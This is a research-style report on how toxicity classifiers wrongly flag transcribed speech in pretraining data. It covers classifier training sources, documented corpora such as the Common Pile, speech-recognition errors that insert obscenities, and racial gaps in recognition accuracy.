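# How Toxicity Classifiers Misfire on Transcribed Speech in Pretraining Data

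## How speech gets into training data and meets a toxicity filter

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most of the corpus is writing, such as web pages, books and computer code. A smaller part is transcribed speech, such as lectures, podcasts, interviews and parliamentary debates. Speech recognition is now cheap enough for a developer to transcribe hundreds of thousands of hours of audio without typists. A transcript produced by a speech recognizer and not corrected by a person is called a machine transcript.

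Developers also clean the corpus before training, and one cleaning step targets toxicity. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of toxicity: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Some developers use a word list, which flags any text containing a listed term, whatever the context. Others use a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for how likely people are to judge it rude, hateful, threatening or obscene.

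The definition of toxicity is meant for comment threads, and most classifiers are trained on written comments and posts. They may wrongly flag a transcript of a sermon about hell, or of a historian reading a slur aloud from a letter.

### One recording, step by step

In an invented example, a speech recognizer turns a forty-minute podcast interview with a retired union organizer into a transcript of roughly 6,000 words. A second program cuts the transcript into segments, and the classifier gives each segment one score between 0 and 1. A segment might be a sentence, a speaker's turn, thirty seconds of speech or the entire interview.

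Halfway through the interview, the organizer repeats what a foreman shouted at him in 1974. That thirty-second segment scores 0.62 for toxicity, and the filter flags anything above the developer's threshold of 0.5. Depending on the rule the developer chose, the filter then deletes either the segment or the whole interview. Whatever text remains goes into the corpus, and the model trains on it with no sign that anything was removed.

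Mistakes can accumulate before a transcript reaches the toxicity filter. If the recognizer mishears a harmless word as an obscene one, the classifier has no audio to check it against. Wang and colleagues describe a usual order of quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering, so a transcript that gets a toxicity score has already passed filters that may have been no better suited to speech.

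The organizer's story is a false positive, a harmless text that the classifier flags. How much false positives matter depends on how many there are and on what one compares them with. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 segments, of which 200 are toxic (the counts are made up):

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic segments | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless segments | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
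| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of all harmless texts that the classifier flags, which here is 490 out of 9,800, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, which here is 150 out of 640, or 23 percent. A developer who sees only the false positive rate will probably be reassured, even though about three in four flagged segments are harmless.

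The two numbers differ because toxic speech is rare in the example. If the same classifier received 10,000 segments, 2,000 of them toxic, and still caught three quarters of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 1,500 toxic segments and 400 harmless ones. Its precision would rise to 79 percent. Precision on a test set full of abusive comments is therefore a poor guide to precision on a collection of lectures.

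The effect of the 490 mistakes also depends on where they fall. Spread evenly, they remove a twentieth of the corpus's harmless speech, and its makeup stays about the same. But the corpus may lose most of one kind of speech if they cluster in stand-up comedy or the testimony of abuse survivors. Removing enough harmless text to change the makeup of the corpus is called over-filtering.

### What a transcript leaves out

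In written text, quotation marks set off someone else's words, and a username or new line shows that another person has started talking. Speakers don't say these cues aloud, so a speech recognizer has to guess the punctuation, and a wrong guess can join the end of one person's sentence to the beginning of the next person's. Many recognizers also don't label speakers, so when an interviewer reads out a hostile letter and a guest answers it, the transcript reads as though one person said everything.

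People also restart their sentences and repeat themselves. In "You idiot, I said to myself, you, you idiot", the speaker repeats an insult directed only at themselves. A simple classifier based on which words occur together will detect the insult but may miss who it is aimed at. Transcription also removes tone of voice, so when two old friends trade insults and laugh, the transcript keeps only the insults.

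Human transcribers can preserve some of this, but later processing may remove it. EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, came with tags giving each speaker's identification number, language and name. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, explain that they cut each tag down to the name, which is still more than most machine transcripts include.

Conversation is its own register, a variety of language tied to a situation, and its distance from web text has been roughly measured. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) tested how well GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, predicted various kinds of text. Its largest version needed 0.91 bits per byte for film and television subtitles and 0.62 for a collection of web pages, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Part of the gap may simply be that dialogue is hard to guess. Much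 of the subtitled speech was scripted, so the comparison probably understates how odd a raw machine transcript of a podcast would look.

### Which corpora contain speech, and who filtered it

The clearest documented case of machine transcripts going through a toxicity filter is the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over 1.1 million of their videos with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. The videos totaled more than 470,000 hours and included lectures, tutorials, speeches and video diaries. The transcripts appealed partly because models could learn conversational speech patterns from them. The team then filtered the transcripts with two small toxicity classifiers trained on online comments, using a listed threshold of 0.1, which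 is low on a scale from 0 to 1.

Filtering cut the YouTube portion of the Common Pile from 1,129,692 documents to 998,104, a loss of just under 12 percent. The toxicity filter could account for most of that loss or almost none of it, because Kandpal and colleagues also screened the transcripts for language and length and give only one figure for all the filters combined. Hansard, the official record of the UK's parliamentary debates, offers a crude comparison. It is also in the Common Pile, and it lost 7 percent of its documents with no toxicity threshold. Some of those were presumably in Welsh, since the source includes the Welsh parliament and the language filter keeps English.

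The YouTube transcripts had to pass a toxicity filter, but Hansard, the record of speech in Parliament, did not. The training recipe then repeated Hansard six times and used the YouTube transcripts once. Hansard therefore made up 1.44 percent of the training mix, about three times YouTube's 0.47 percent, even though the filtered YouTube text was nearly twice the size. Kandpal and colleagues set these weights partly by training small models on single sources and comparing their benchmark scores, and partly by assuming that their smaller sources were good.

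Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), includes transcripts of even more videos. It has transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos, under the name YouTube Commons (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). The Common Pile team left this collection out because it could not be confident of the licensing information. *Common Corpus* describes a toxicity filter for public-domain material, much of it books and periodicals at least 80 years old. That description does not cover the videos, which are under a Creative Commons license and not in the public domain, so it is unclear whether anybody filtered the transcripts.

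*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) explains why old books needed a new toxicity classifier. On a sample of the corpus, an existing classifier built for modern web text tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and it seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". This evidence comes from written text, much of it scanned, and none from speech, but it shows that a text's form alone can change its toxicity score. The missing punctuation and false starts in transcribed speech may therefore also affect scores, though not necessarily by raising them.

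The Pile, an older corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in January 2021, contains speech that humans wrote down. Video owners or volunteers added the captions in its YouTube portion, and professional transcribers and translators produced the EuroParl text. The corpus also includes a large set of film and television subtitles. Together the three sources make up just under 3 percent of the Pile by weight. Gao and colleagues ran a profanity checker over the Pile, but they used it to measure profanity rather than to filter the text, and said they preferred to "document rather than eliminate" worrying material. The checker flagged the German article "die" as profane in any context, so they restricted the measurement to English sentences.

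The most famous case, OpenAI's reported use of more than a million hours of YouTube videos, is also the least documented. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4* and Fortune (2024) both relay an April 2024 New York Times report. According to Business Standard's *How tech giants cut corners to harvest data for AI* (2024), OpenAI built Whisper after running out of reputable English text online, and some employees discussed whether transcribing YouTube might break the site's rules. This journalism is based on people with knowledge of those conversations and doesn't show whether or how OpenAI scored the transcripts for toxicity.

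| Collection | Who made the text | Documents | Toxicity filter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile, YouTube | Whisper | 1,129,692 | Yes, threshold 0.1 | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Common Pile, UK Hansard | Official record | 51,552 | None listed | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Common Corpus, YouTube Commons | Unclear | 2,063,066 | Unclear | Langlais and colleagues |
| The Pile, YouTube Subtitles | Video owners, volunteers | 173,651 | Measured only | Biderman and colleagues |
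| The Pile, OpenSubtitles | Unknown | 446,612 | Measured only | Biderman and colleagues |
| The Pile, EuroParl | Professionals | 69,814 | Measured only | Biderman and colleagues |

### How common harm filters are

Most models have no such documentation. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) searched 55 technical reports on English language models, chosen mainly from public leaderboards, for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate". They sorted what they found into eight strategies. Some of these hardly count as filtering for harm. BERT and other early models, for example, used sources that researchers already trusted, such as Wikipedia.

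Their summary table covers 37 distinct models, usually listing only the newest in each family. Four of them used a toxicity classifier: Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and OLMo. Three, including Gemma, used word lists or similar rules, so only six of the 37 are on record as using either method. One model, Falcon, also blocked whole websites by address. Four reports cited an internal safety policy, and ten, including those for DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, mentioned no harm filter.

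A developer may have filtered its data even if its report doesn't mention it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers do not release the scripts they used, and that recent reports describe their filters in very general terms. Gemma's report, for example, has only a few lines about heuristics and classifiers. Their survey also has at least one error. It lists the Pile as a corpus from which a profanity checker removed toxic content, but the Pile's own paper contradicts this. The survey covers models only up to around the end of 2024, so it is a poor guide to what the leading laboratories do now.

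The same authors ran seven filters on web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and counted how many sentences naming a known person each filter removed. The results varied with the demographic group of the person named, so each filter has a range:

- The longer-established of two word lists removed 1.6 to 4.2 percent.
- A classifier of the same general type as the Common Pile's, trained on the same set of comments, removed 0.3 to 0.9 percent.
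- Two quality filters, which discard text that looks too unlike a reference collection, removed between 11 and 45 percent.

The experiment gives figures only for written text. They may not carry over to transcripts, which resemble neither web pages nor Wikipedia articles. If they did, toxicity classifiers would be a minor cause of loss compared with quality filters.

### Three kinds of evidence

Tests on machine transcripts are the most relevant because they include the speech recognizer's mistakes, but few exist. Tests on human transcripts, such as captions or parliamentary records, show how a classifier performs on spoken language that a person has cleaned up. The largest group of studies uses written text (comments, posts and web pages), and its results apply to speech only by analogy.

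No published study appears to cover every step from audio to trained model. The Common Pile comes closest. It transcribed audio from YouTube, filtered the transcripts and trained two models on a mix that included them. It did not train a matching model with the unfiltered transcripts, and that comparison might not have detected any effect because YouTube made up less than half a percent of the mix.

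## Choosing a classifier by what it was trained on

A toxicity classifier reproduces the judgments in its training examples, so a developer needs to know where that text came from and who labeled it. Among the filters that developers have documented using on pretraining data, the older ones learned from ordinary online comments, and several newer ones learned from web pages that a language model labeled. Most did not learn from adversarially collected text, meaning examples that someone wrote or selected because they fool a classifier. None is known to have learned from transcripts of speech.

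### Word lists and Perspective

A word list consists of terms that somebody chose and has no training data. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, deleted every page with a term from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words, which disproportionately removed text in African American English. Arnett and colleagues found a simpler failure in a set of historical newspapers, where "bitch" appeared often and always meant a female dog or other animal. A word list's failures are at least predictable, because anyone can read the list and guess that it would flag a podcast for dog breeders.

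Perspective API is a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and counted 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. The service is still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will shut down after December 31, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. So new projects can't use it, though its scores still influence other filters.

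Those judgments came from people rating online comments. Under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which is the usual one, a comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the rating instructions let either part suffice, so raters applied a looser test than the published one. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were, and it retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

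Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which is roughly 90 words, or a little over half a minute of speech. This limit was missing from its documentation.

### Filters that learned from Jigsaw's comments

Jigsaw released labeled comments through public competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, one contest used about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. An earlier one used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Most of the well-known open filters were trained on these comments, whose writers were not trying to trick a model.

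Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from all three of Jigsaw's toxicity competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", which is a serious drawback when filtering recorded conversation.

*Dolma* (2024), which documents a three-trillion-token corpus, describes two small filters built with fastText, a fast program that classifies text mainly by the words in it. Both learned from the Wikipedia comments, which carried tags such as "toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". The team grouped the tags differently for each filter:

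- For the "hate" filter, comments with no tag, or only the "obscene" tag, counted as harmless. All the others counted as hate.
- For the "NSFW" filter, every comment with the "obscene" tag counted as a hit, and all the others counted as harmless.

The name "hate" is misleading because insults that mention no group also count. The Common Pile used this pair of filters on its YouTube transcripts, so its filtering depended on how raters had judged arguments about Wikipedia edits.

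Nvidia built a filter to reproduce Perspective, whose rate limits made it impractical for billions of web documents. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) used Perspective itself on Reddit conversations, dropping any that scored 0.5 or higher. For web documents, they trained DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model, on 320,000 examples from two Jigsaw competitions rather than on Perspective's scores. On 50,000 web documents, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's.

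A high correlation with Perspective is reassuring only where Perspective is right. Parmar and colleagues checked both classifiers against 500 documents labeled by annotators. Given one toxic and one harmless document, the Nvidia filter would score the toxic one higher about 83 percent of the time, and Perspective 85 percent. The two are about equally good on web pages and probably share many of their mistakes. The Nvidia filter gave high toxicity scores to pages on "sensitive subjects" such as war and protest, though most of those pages were news articles and the category ranked third of 27 for its share of high-quality documents.

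HateBERT is a version of BERT, an early Google language model, trained further on comments from communities that Reddit had banned. This made it familiar with abusive language but did not teach it which text to label toxic. Although it often appears in lists of toxicity classifiers, a developer still has to train it on labeled examples before it can work as one, and its mistakes will depend heavily on those examples.

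### Filters that learned from a language model's labels

Recent filters are often trained on data other than comments. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) prompted a language model to label 3 million web pages, then used 258,000 of them, with a reduced share of safe pages, to train and test a smaller model, HarmFormer. The team tried HateBERT as a base but chose Longformer, which handles longer texts. HarmFormer's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful pages caught, was 85 percent. But the test pages were labeled with the same prompt, so the score measures how well HarmFormer reproduces those labels more than whether the labels are right.

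*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) applies a similar approach to Portuguese. Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from China, rated 700,000 documents for toxicity and educational quality, and small classifiers were trained to predict its ratings. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter trained on a much smaller set of 10,000 expert-annotated examples. The filter scores each text by two methods and keeps the higher score, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. This produces more false positives, since a mistake by either method is enough to flag a harmless text.

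Web pages include news reports, essays and interviews, so these filters' training data contains long discussions of violence and bigotry. They may handle lectures better than filters trained on comments. This is a guess based on written text, and it may not apply to a chaotic four-person podcast, which doesn't look much like a web page.

Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models adapted to screen what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. The developer writes the policy into the prompt and could specify, for example, that a witness repeating a slur in testimony is harmless. Hartmann and colleagues note that this lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity, and that developers record prompt versions no more carefully than they recorded model versions.

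Large models are also slow. Arnett and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, took 3.43 hours to classify 100,000 passages on one high-end GPU, while a small classifier took 5 minutes. The Common Pile's 470,000 hours of video would split into about 56 million thirty-second segments. At those speeds, and ignoring differences in passage length, Llama would take about 80 days on one GPU and the small classifier about two days. A developer with hundreds of GPUs could still use Llama.

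### Which tools used adversarial text

There are two well-known adversarial collections. ToxiGen used GPT-3 to write about 274,000 short statements about minority groups, and for part of the set it steered GPT-3 toward statements that a classifier would get wrong. For the dynamically generated hate datasets, trained annotators wrote about 40,000 entries over four rounds, trying to fool a classifier that the researchers retrained after each round.

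ToxiGen released a version of HateBERT trained on its statements, so a tool with "HateBERT" in its name may or may not have been trained on adversarial text. The first Llama Guard was trained partly on prompts from people trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Those prompts are hostile, but their writers were not trying to fool a classifier.

| Tool | Text it learned from | Source of the labels | Adversarial text |
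|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Online comments, incompletely documented | Human raters | None documented |
| Detoxify | Comments from three Jigsaw competitions | Human raters | No |
| Dolma's two filters | Wikipedia discussion comments | Human raters | No |
| Nvidia's filter | 320,000 Jigsaw comments | Human raters | No |
| HarmFormer | Web pages | Language model | No |
| Tucano 2's classifiers | Portuguese documents | Language model | No |
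| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | Machine-written statements | The prompts that produced them | Partly |

Training on adversarial text might even help, because both collections include many harmless statements about the groups that the hateful ones attack. This makes it harder for a model to label a statement hateful just because it names a group. But roughly half of each collection is hateful, far more than in any set of lectures, and all of the text is short and written. A filter trained on it could still greatly overestimate how much of a transcript is hateful.

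### How a word becomes a false cue

Ordinary comments can mislead a classifier without anybody trying to. Suppose a training set has 10,000 comments, of which 800 are toxic. The counts are invented, but 8 percent is also the toxic share of the 1.8 million comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The word "gay" appears in 200 of them, mostly as an insult:

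| | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with the word | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Comments without it | 680 | 9,120 | 7% |

1. During training, the model adjusts itself to make fewer mistakes on these comments. Raising the score whenever the word appears helps, because 60 percent of the comments containing it are toxic.
2. A very simple model with nothing else to go on would end up giving any text with the word a score of about 0.6.
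3. A developer then runs the model on podcasts. The word appears in 1,000 segments, many of them from gay hosts talking about their lives, and only 20 of those segments are toxic.
4. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags all 1,000 segments, and 980 of them are false positives.

The model learned a pattern that holds in the comments but not in the podcasts. A real classifier also weighs the surrounding words, so it would not fail this completely, but it has the same tendency. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) attributes Perspective's high scores on comments with words such as "gay" and "woman" to this tendency, since the training comments often used those words disrespectfully. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Reading context does not fully solve the problem. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier work showing that BERT,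 which takes in the whole sentence, still gave too much weight to words for groups and neglected the words around them.

One remedy is to add harmless examples. In the invented training set, adding 1,300 more harmless comments that contain the word would lower the toxic share of comments containing it to 8 percent. Jigsaw tried this on real data. *Nuanced Metrics* reports that the bias had been worst in short comments, and that the added examples reduced it there to the level in longer comments but did not eliminate it. Short transcript segments give a classifier as little context as short comments do.

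Classifiers can also learn to treat swear words as a false sign of toxicity, even when raters are instructed to avoid this. Jigsaw told its raters not to label profanity as toxic when it was used positively. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, collected 500 harmless social media posts with swearing, many of them enthusiastic, and 500 toxic ones. Perspective scored 61 percent of the harmless posts above 0.9, compared with 87 percent of the toxic posts. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding fault with other people's labels, but it released the posts so that others could check.

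### The chess comments

The best-known example of false cues began on June 28, 2020, when YouTube blocked the chess channel of Antonio Radić, known as Agadmator, while he was presenting a podcast about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content but gave no specific reason, and it restored the channel within 24 hours. Radić speculated that phrases like "black against white" had set off an automatic filter.

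Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh asked in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020) whether hate speech classifiers could make that mistake. They studied written comments rather than Radić's podcast or any transcript, collecting 681,995 comments by 172,034 users on 8,818 videos from five chess channels, including Radić's. They ran two classifiers on the comments, one trained on Twitter posts and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum, and then read samples of what the classifiers had flagged.

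| | Trained on Twitter | Trained on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Flagged comments checked by hand | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless | 87 | 82 |
| Hateful | 5 | 15 |
| Unclear | 8 | 3 |

In a separate sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged, 82.4 percent were harmless, 11.9 percent were hateful and 5.7 percent were unclear. The study also released 1,000 flagged comments that people had verified as harmless. The sample contained only about 824 such comments, so some of the released ones must have come from elsewhere. One flagged comment began "White's attack on Black is brutal."

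Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh call 82.4 percent a high false positive rate, but that figure is the share of flagged comments that were flagged wrongly. Based on the hand-checked samples, the Twitter-trained classifier wrongly flagged only about 1.1 percent of all the chess comments, and the forum-trained one about 0.35 percent. Their precision was still very poor, at 5 and 15 percent respectively.

The study suggests that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the classifiers. That seems likely, but the study did not test this by replacing the words. A word-association test, which in effect asked "black is to slave as white is to what?", supports the broader point that these words are used differently in chess. Models built from comments on Fox News and CNN videos returned "slavemaster", while the model built from chess comments returned "slave".

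The study never established why YouTube blocked Radić, and its two classifiers are not known to be YouTube's, so it does not prove that a speech filter was responsible. The comments fit the definition of adversarially collected text because the researchers selected them for fooling a classifier, but the researchers used them as a test, and nobody had written them to deceive. Chess commentators say the same words aloud, probably more often than fans write them, so a classifier could well flag transcripts wrongly more often than comments.

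### Celadon, a filter trained on the text it judges

The alternative is to train a filter on the kind of text it will classify. Celadon, the filter that Langlais and colleagues made for the old books and periodicals in Common Corpus, is a useful precedent. Many of those texts are scans, full of errors from the software that converts page images into text, just as machine transcripts are full of recognition errors. The web-text classifier that Arnett and colleagues found unsuited to old books gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to a Bible passage about food laws and tithes, and 0.97 to a French description, printed largely in capitals, of a church bell.

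They took 2 million passages from 13 historical collections in nine languages, after running software to correct some of the scanning errors. People scored only 15 passages by hand, and the team used those scores to refine a prompt and choose among three language models. Claude 3 Haiku often scored too high or refused to answer, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1's scores were closest to the human ones, so the team used it to label all 2 million passages.

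Each passage got a score from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of bias: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A passage that objectively mentioned a stereotype or a violent act got 0, and one that openly promoted hatred or called for violence got 3. The scale therefore separates saying something offensive from discussing it. The human scorers also didn't raise a score for a slur alone, so that a single word would not decide the label.

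Celadon is a small DeBERTa model with five outputs, one per problem. The team trained it on about 641,000 of the 2 million passages. Most of the 2 million were harmless, so the team limited the passages that scored 0 on every problem to the number that scored above 0 on at least one. During training, each score was weighted in proportion to the logarithm of one plus the model's errors on it, so the scores it kept getting wrong counted more.

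The team then tested Celadon on about 133,000 passages it had not seen:

| Problem | Training passages scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender or sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

(The paper labels all five sets of results "Race/Origin", apparently by mistake, so this table matches them to the problems by their order.)

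The accuracy column overstates how well Celadon performs. If the test passages resembled the training passages, a program that always answered 0 for disability would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Weighted accuracy corrects for this by giving rare scores more influence, and Celadon's weighted accuracy of around 70 to 75 percent is decent but not impressive. When Celadon was wrong, it tended to guess one level too low, which suits a team worried about over-filtering.

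Llama 3.1 also labeled the test passages, so these numbers measure agreement with Llama, not with people. Fifteen hand-scored passages are very few for nine languages and five problems. The study also didn't report how the old classifier would have done on the same test. Celadon is therefore a good example of how to carry out the procedure, but weak evidence that the procedure reduces false positives.

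A transcript version would start with machine-transcribed segments, with recognition errors left in, from the podcasts, lectures and interviews that the developer plans to filter. People would need to score at least hundreds of these segments, including many that contain quoted insults, sermons and crime stories. They should also listen to the audio to recognize jokes.

Labels made for one kind of text can work poorly on another. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, reused Celadon's labels to train a filter for modern web pages in nine languages. Because toxic examples were scarce, the team counted any passage with a total score above 0 as toxic, then removed the highest-scoring 5 percent of pages in each language. But Llama 3.1 had been very sensitive to any description of violence when assigning the labels. In Celadon's training data, roughly seven in ten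 passages with any score above 0 had one for violence. The Apertus filter may therefore have largely learned to detect descriptions of violent events, which would make it a poor choice for filtering history podcasts.

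## Transcribing the speech, and the toxic words this adds or loses

A toxicity classifier scores the words in a transcript, which may differ from the words in the recording. A speech recognizer can add an obscenity that nobody said or omit one that somebody did. Most research on these errors compares machine transcripts with the audio or with a careful human transcript. Very little of it also runs a toxicity classifier, so claims about the effect on filtering are mostly inferences.

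### How a recognizer chooses between similar words

Many words sound nearly alike, so a recognizer chooses among them by how well each fits the sound and how likely it is to appear among the surrounding words. Older recognizers used an acoustic model for the first task and a separate language model for the second. Whisper does both in one network, which produces the transcript piece by piece. Some newer recognizers, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, feed the audio into a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

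Suppose someone in a children's video says "now we have a crab" over loud music. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Candidate | Fit to the sound | Likelihood after "now we have a" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| crab | 0.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00006 |
| crap | 0.3 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |

The recognizer prints "crap", even though "crab" fits the sound twice as well. In a quiet recording, "crab" might score 0.9 for sound and "crap" 0.05, and the recognizer would print "crab". So mistakes like this should be most common where the sound is unclear or unlike the recognizer's training audio.

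The likelihoods depend on the training text, and most text is by and for adults. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, asked BERT to finish the sentence "I love" with either "corn" or "porn", and it rated "porn" as more likely.

### Obscenities in children's videos

The same study is the best evidence that recognizers make this mistake on real recordings. Ramesh and colleagues collected about 7,000 videos from 24 children's channels, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. (The paper gives two totals, 7,013 and 7,103, and its channel counts add up to 7,013.) They compared transcripts from two commercial recognizers, Amazon Transcribe and the one behind YouTube's automatic captions.

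To find suspicious words, the researchers merged a public list of offensive terms with 76 taboo words that young children had used in a field study. They then removed nationalities, religions, and any word that appeared at least five times in the subtitles of 57 G-rated movies, which left 1,301 words. Many of these can be harmless, such as "ho" in a Santa Claus video, so the researchers picked out 16 that are unambiguously inappropriate. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of the 16 in its YouTube or Amazon transcript.

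Two people then listened to 100 randomly chosen passages in which a transcript contained one of five very strong words, and found that nobody had said the word in any of them. Elsewhere in the transcripts, "brave like Heracles" was transcribed as "rape like Heracles", and a toy's beach towel as a "bitch towel". The team noticed such errors around background music, songs, baby talk, child speakers and people speaking English as a second language. Some videos with no speech still got transcripts, a few of which contained hate speech.

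The result of zero out of 100 is largely due to the kind of video. Presenters on Sesame Street don't swear, so almost every obscenity in a transcript must be a mistake. On a comedy podcast, the same recognizer might make just as many mistakes, but they would be a small fraction of the obscenities in the transcript.

The two recognizers also differed enormously on the same videos. The totals here are sums of the paper's channel counts:

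| | YouTube | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with any of the 1,301 words | 2,768 | 3,672 |
| Uses of the 16 worst words, all channels | 57 | 813 |
| Uses on Ryan's World (1,437 videos) | 9 | 383 |
| Uses on Sesame Street (2,405 videos) | 2 | 122 |
| Uses on Moonbug Kids (632 videos) | 31 | 63 |

Amazon's transcripts had 14 times as many of the worst words as the other set. A developer who filtered both sets with a short word list would lose far more of the Amazon transcripts, even though the children heard the same audio.

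Ramesh and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They blanked out the obscene word, listed words with similar spelling or sound, and had a language model choose the one that best fit the sentence. The best combination, a model called Megatron choosing among similarly spelled words, fixed 25.36 percent of Amazon's errors and 28.24 percent of YouTube's. It corrected "bitch towel" to "beach towel", for example. However, about one in six of its top choices was another taboo word.

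Those percentages overstate how well the method works, because the test included only errors that could be fixed by changing one word. However, the models date from 2022 or earlier, and a current language model would probably do better. The correct word was among Megatron's top five choices about 40 percent of the time, so even this older model could help someone correcting transcripts by hand.

### Whose speech gets more errors

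Researchers usually judge speech recognizers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Transcribing "we have a crab" as "we have a crap" gives an error rate of 25 percent, and so does leaving out the "a". Word error rate therefore doesn't distinguish invented obscenities from trivial slips, but speakers whose speech is transcribed with more errors overall probably get more of both.

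Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of interviews. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The average error rate was above 50 percent for 23 percent of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6 percent of the white speakers' clips. The gap was just as large when the two groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues blamed the acoustic models rather than the language models.

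Recognizers have become much more accurate since then, but the gap persists. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognizers on American speakers reading the same set of sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers, but that was still three times its rate for white speakers, one of the widest relative gaps. The gap for Whisper large-v3 was small enough to be due to chance.

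Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) found far higher error rates when nurses talked with patients at home. The figures for that study come from a review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap, but it tested the recognizers in 2022 on only 16 speakers reading word lists.

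| Study | Speech | Recognizer | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | Average of five | 35% | 19% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Nurse and patient | Amazon (median) | 50% | 33% |
| Scott and colleagues | Word lists | Average of four | 20% | 15% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Read sentences | Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Read sentences | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |

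The most detailed recent study of conversational speech covers African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) ran five open recognizers on 10,036 utterances from interviews. Error rates ranged from 28.5 percent, for a very small version of Whisper, to 56.4 percent. Larger recognizers would presumably do better. The study had no white speakers for comparison.

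Mojarad and Tang measured the effect of two features of the dialect. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised an utterance's error rate by about 10 to 14 percentage points. Dropping the end of a consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly made recognizers get that one word wrong. The second kind of error could easily matter to a toxicity filter, since "ask" without its "k" sounds like "ass". But Mojarad and Tang didn't count how often errors produced obscene words, and no published study appears to have broken such errors down by race or dialect.

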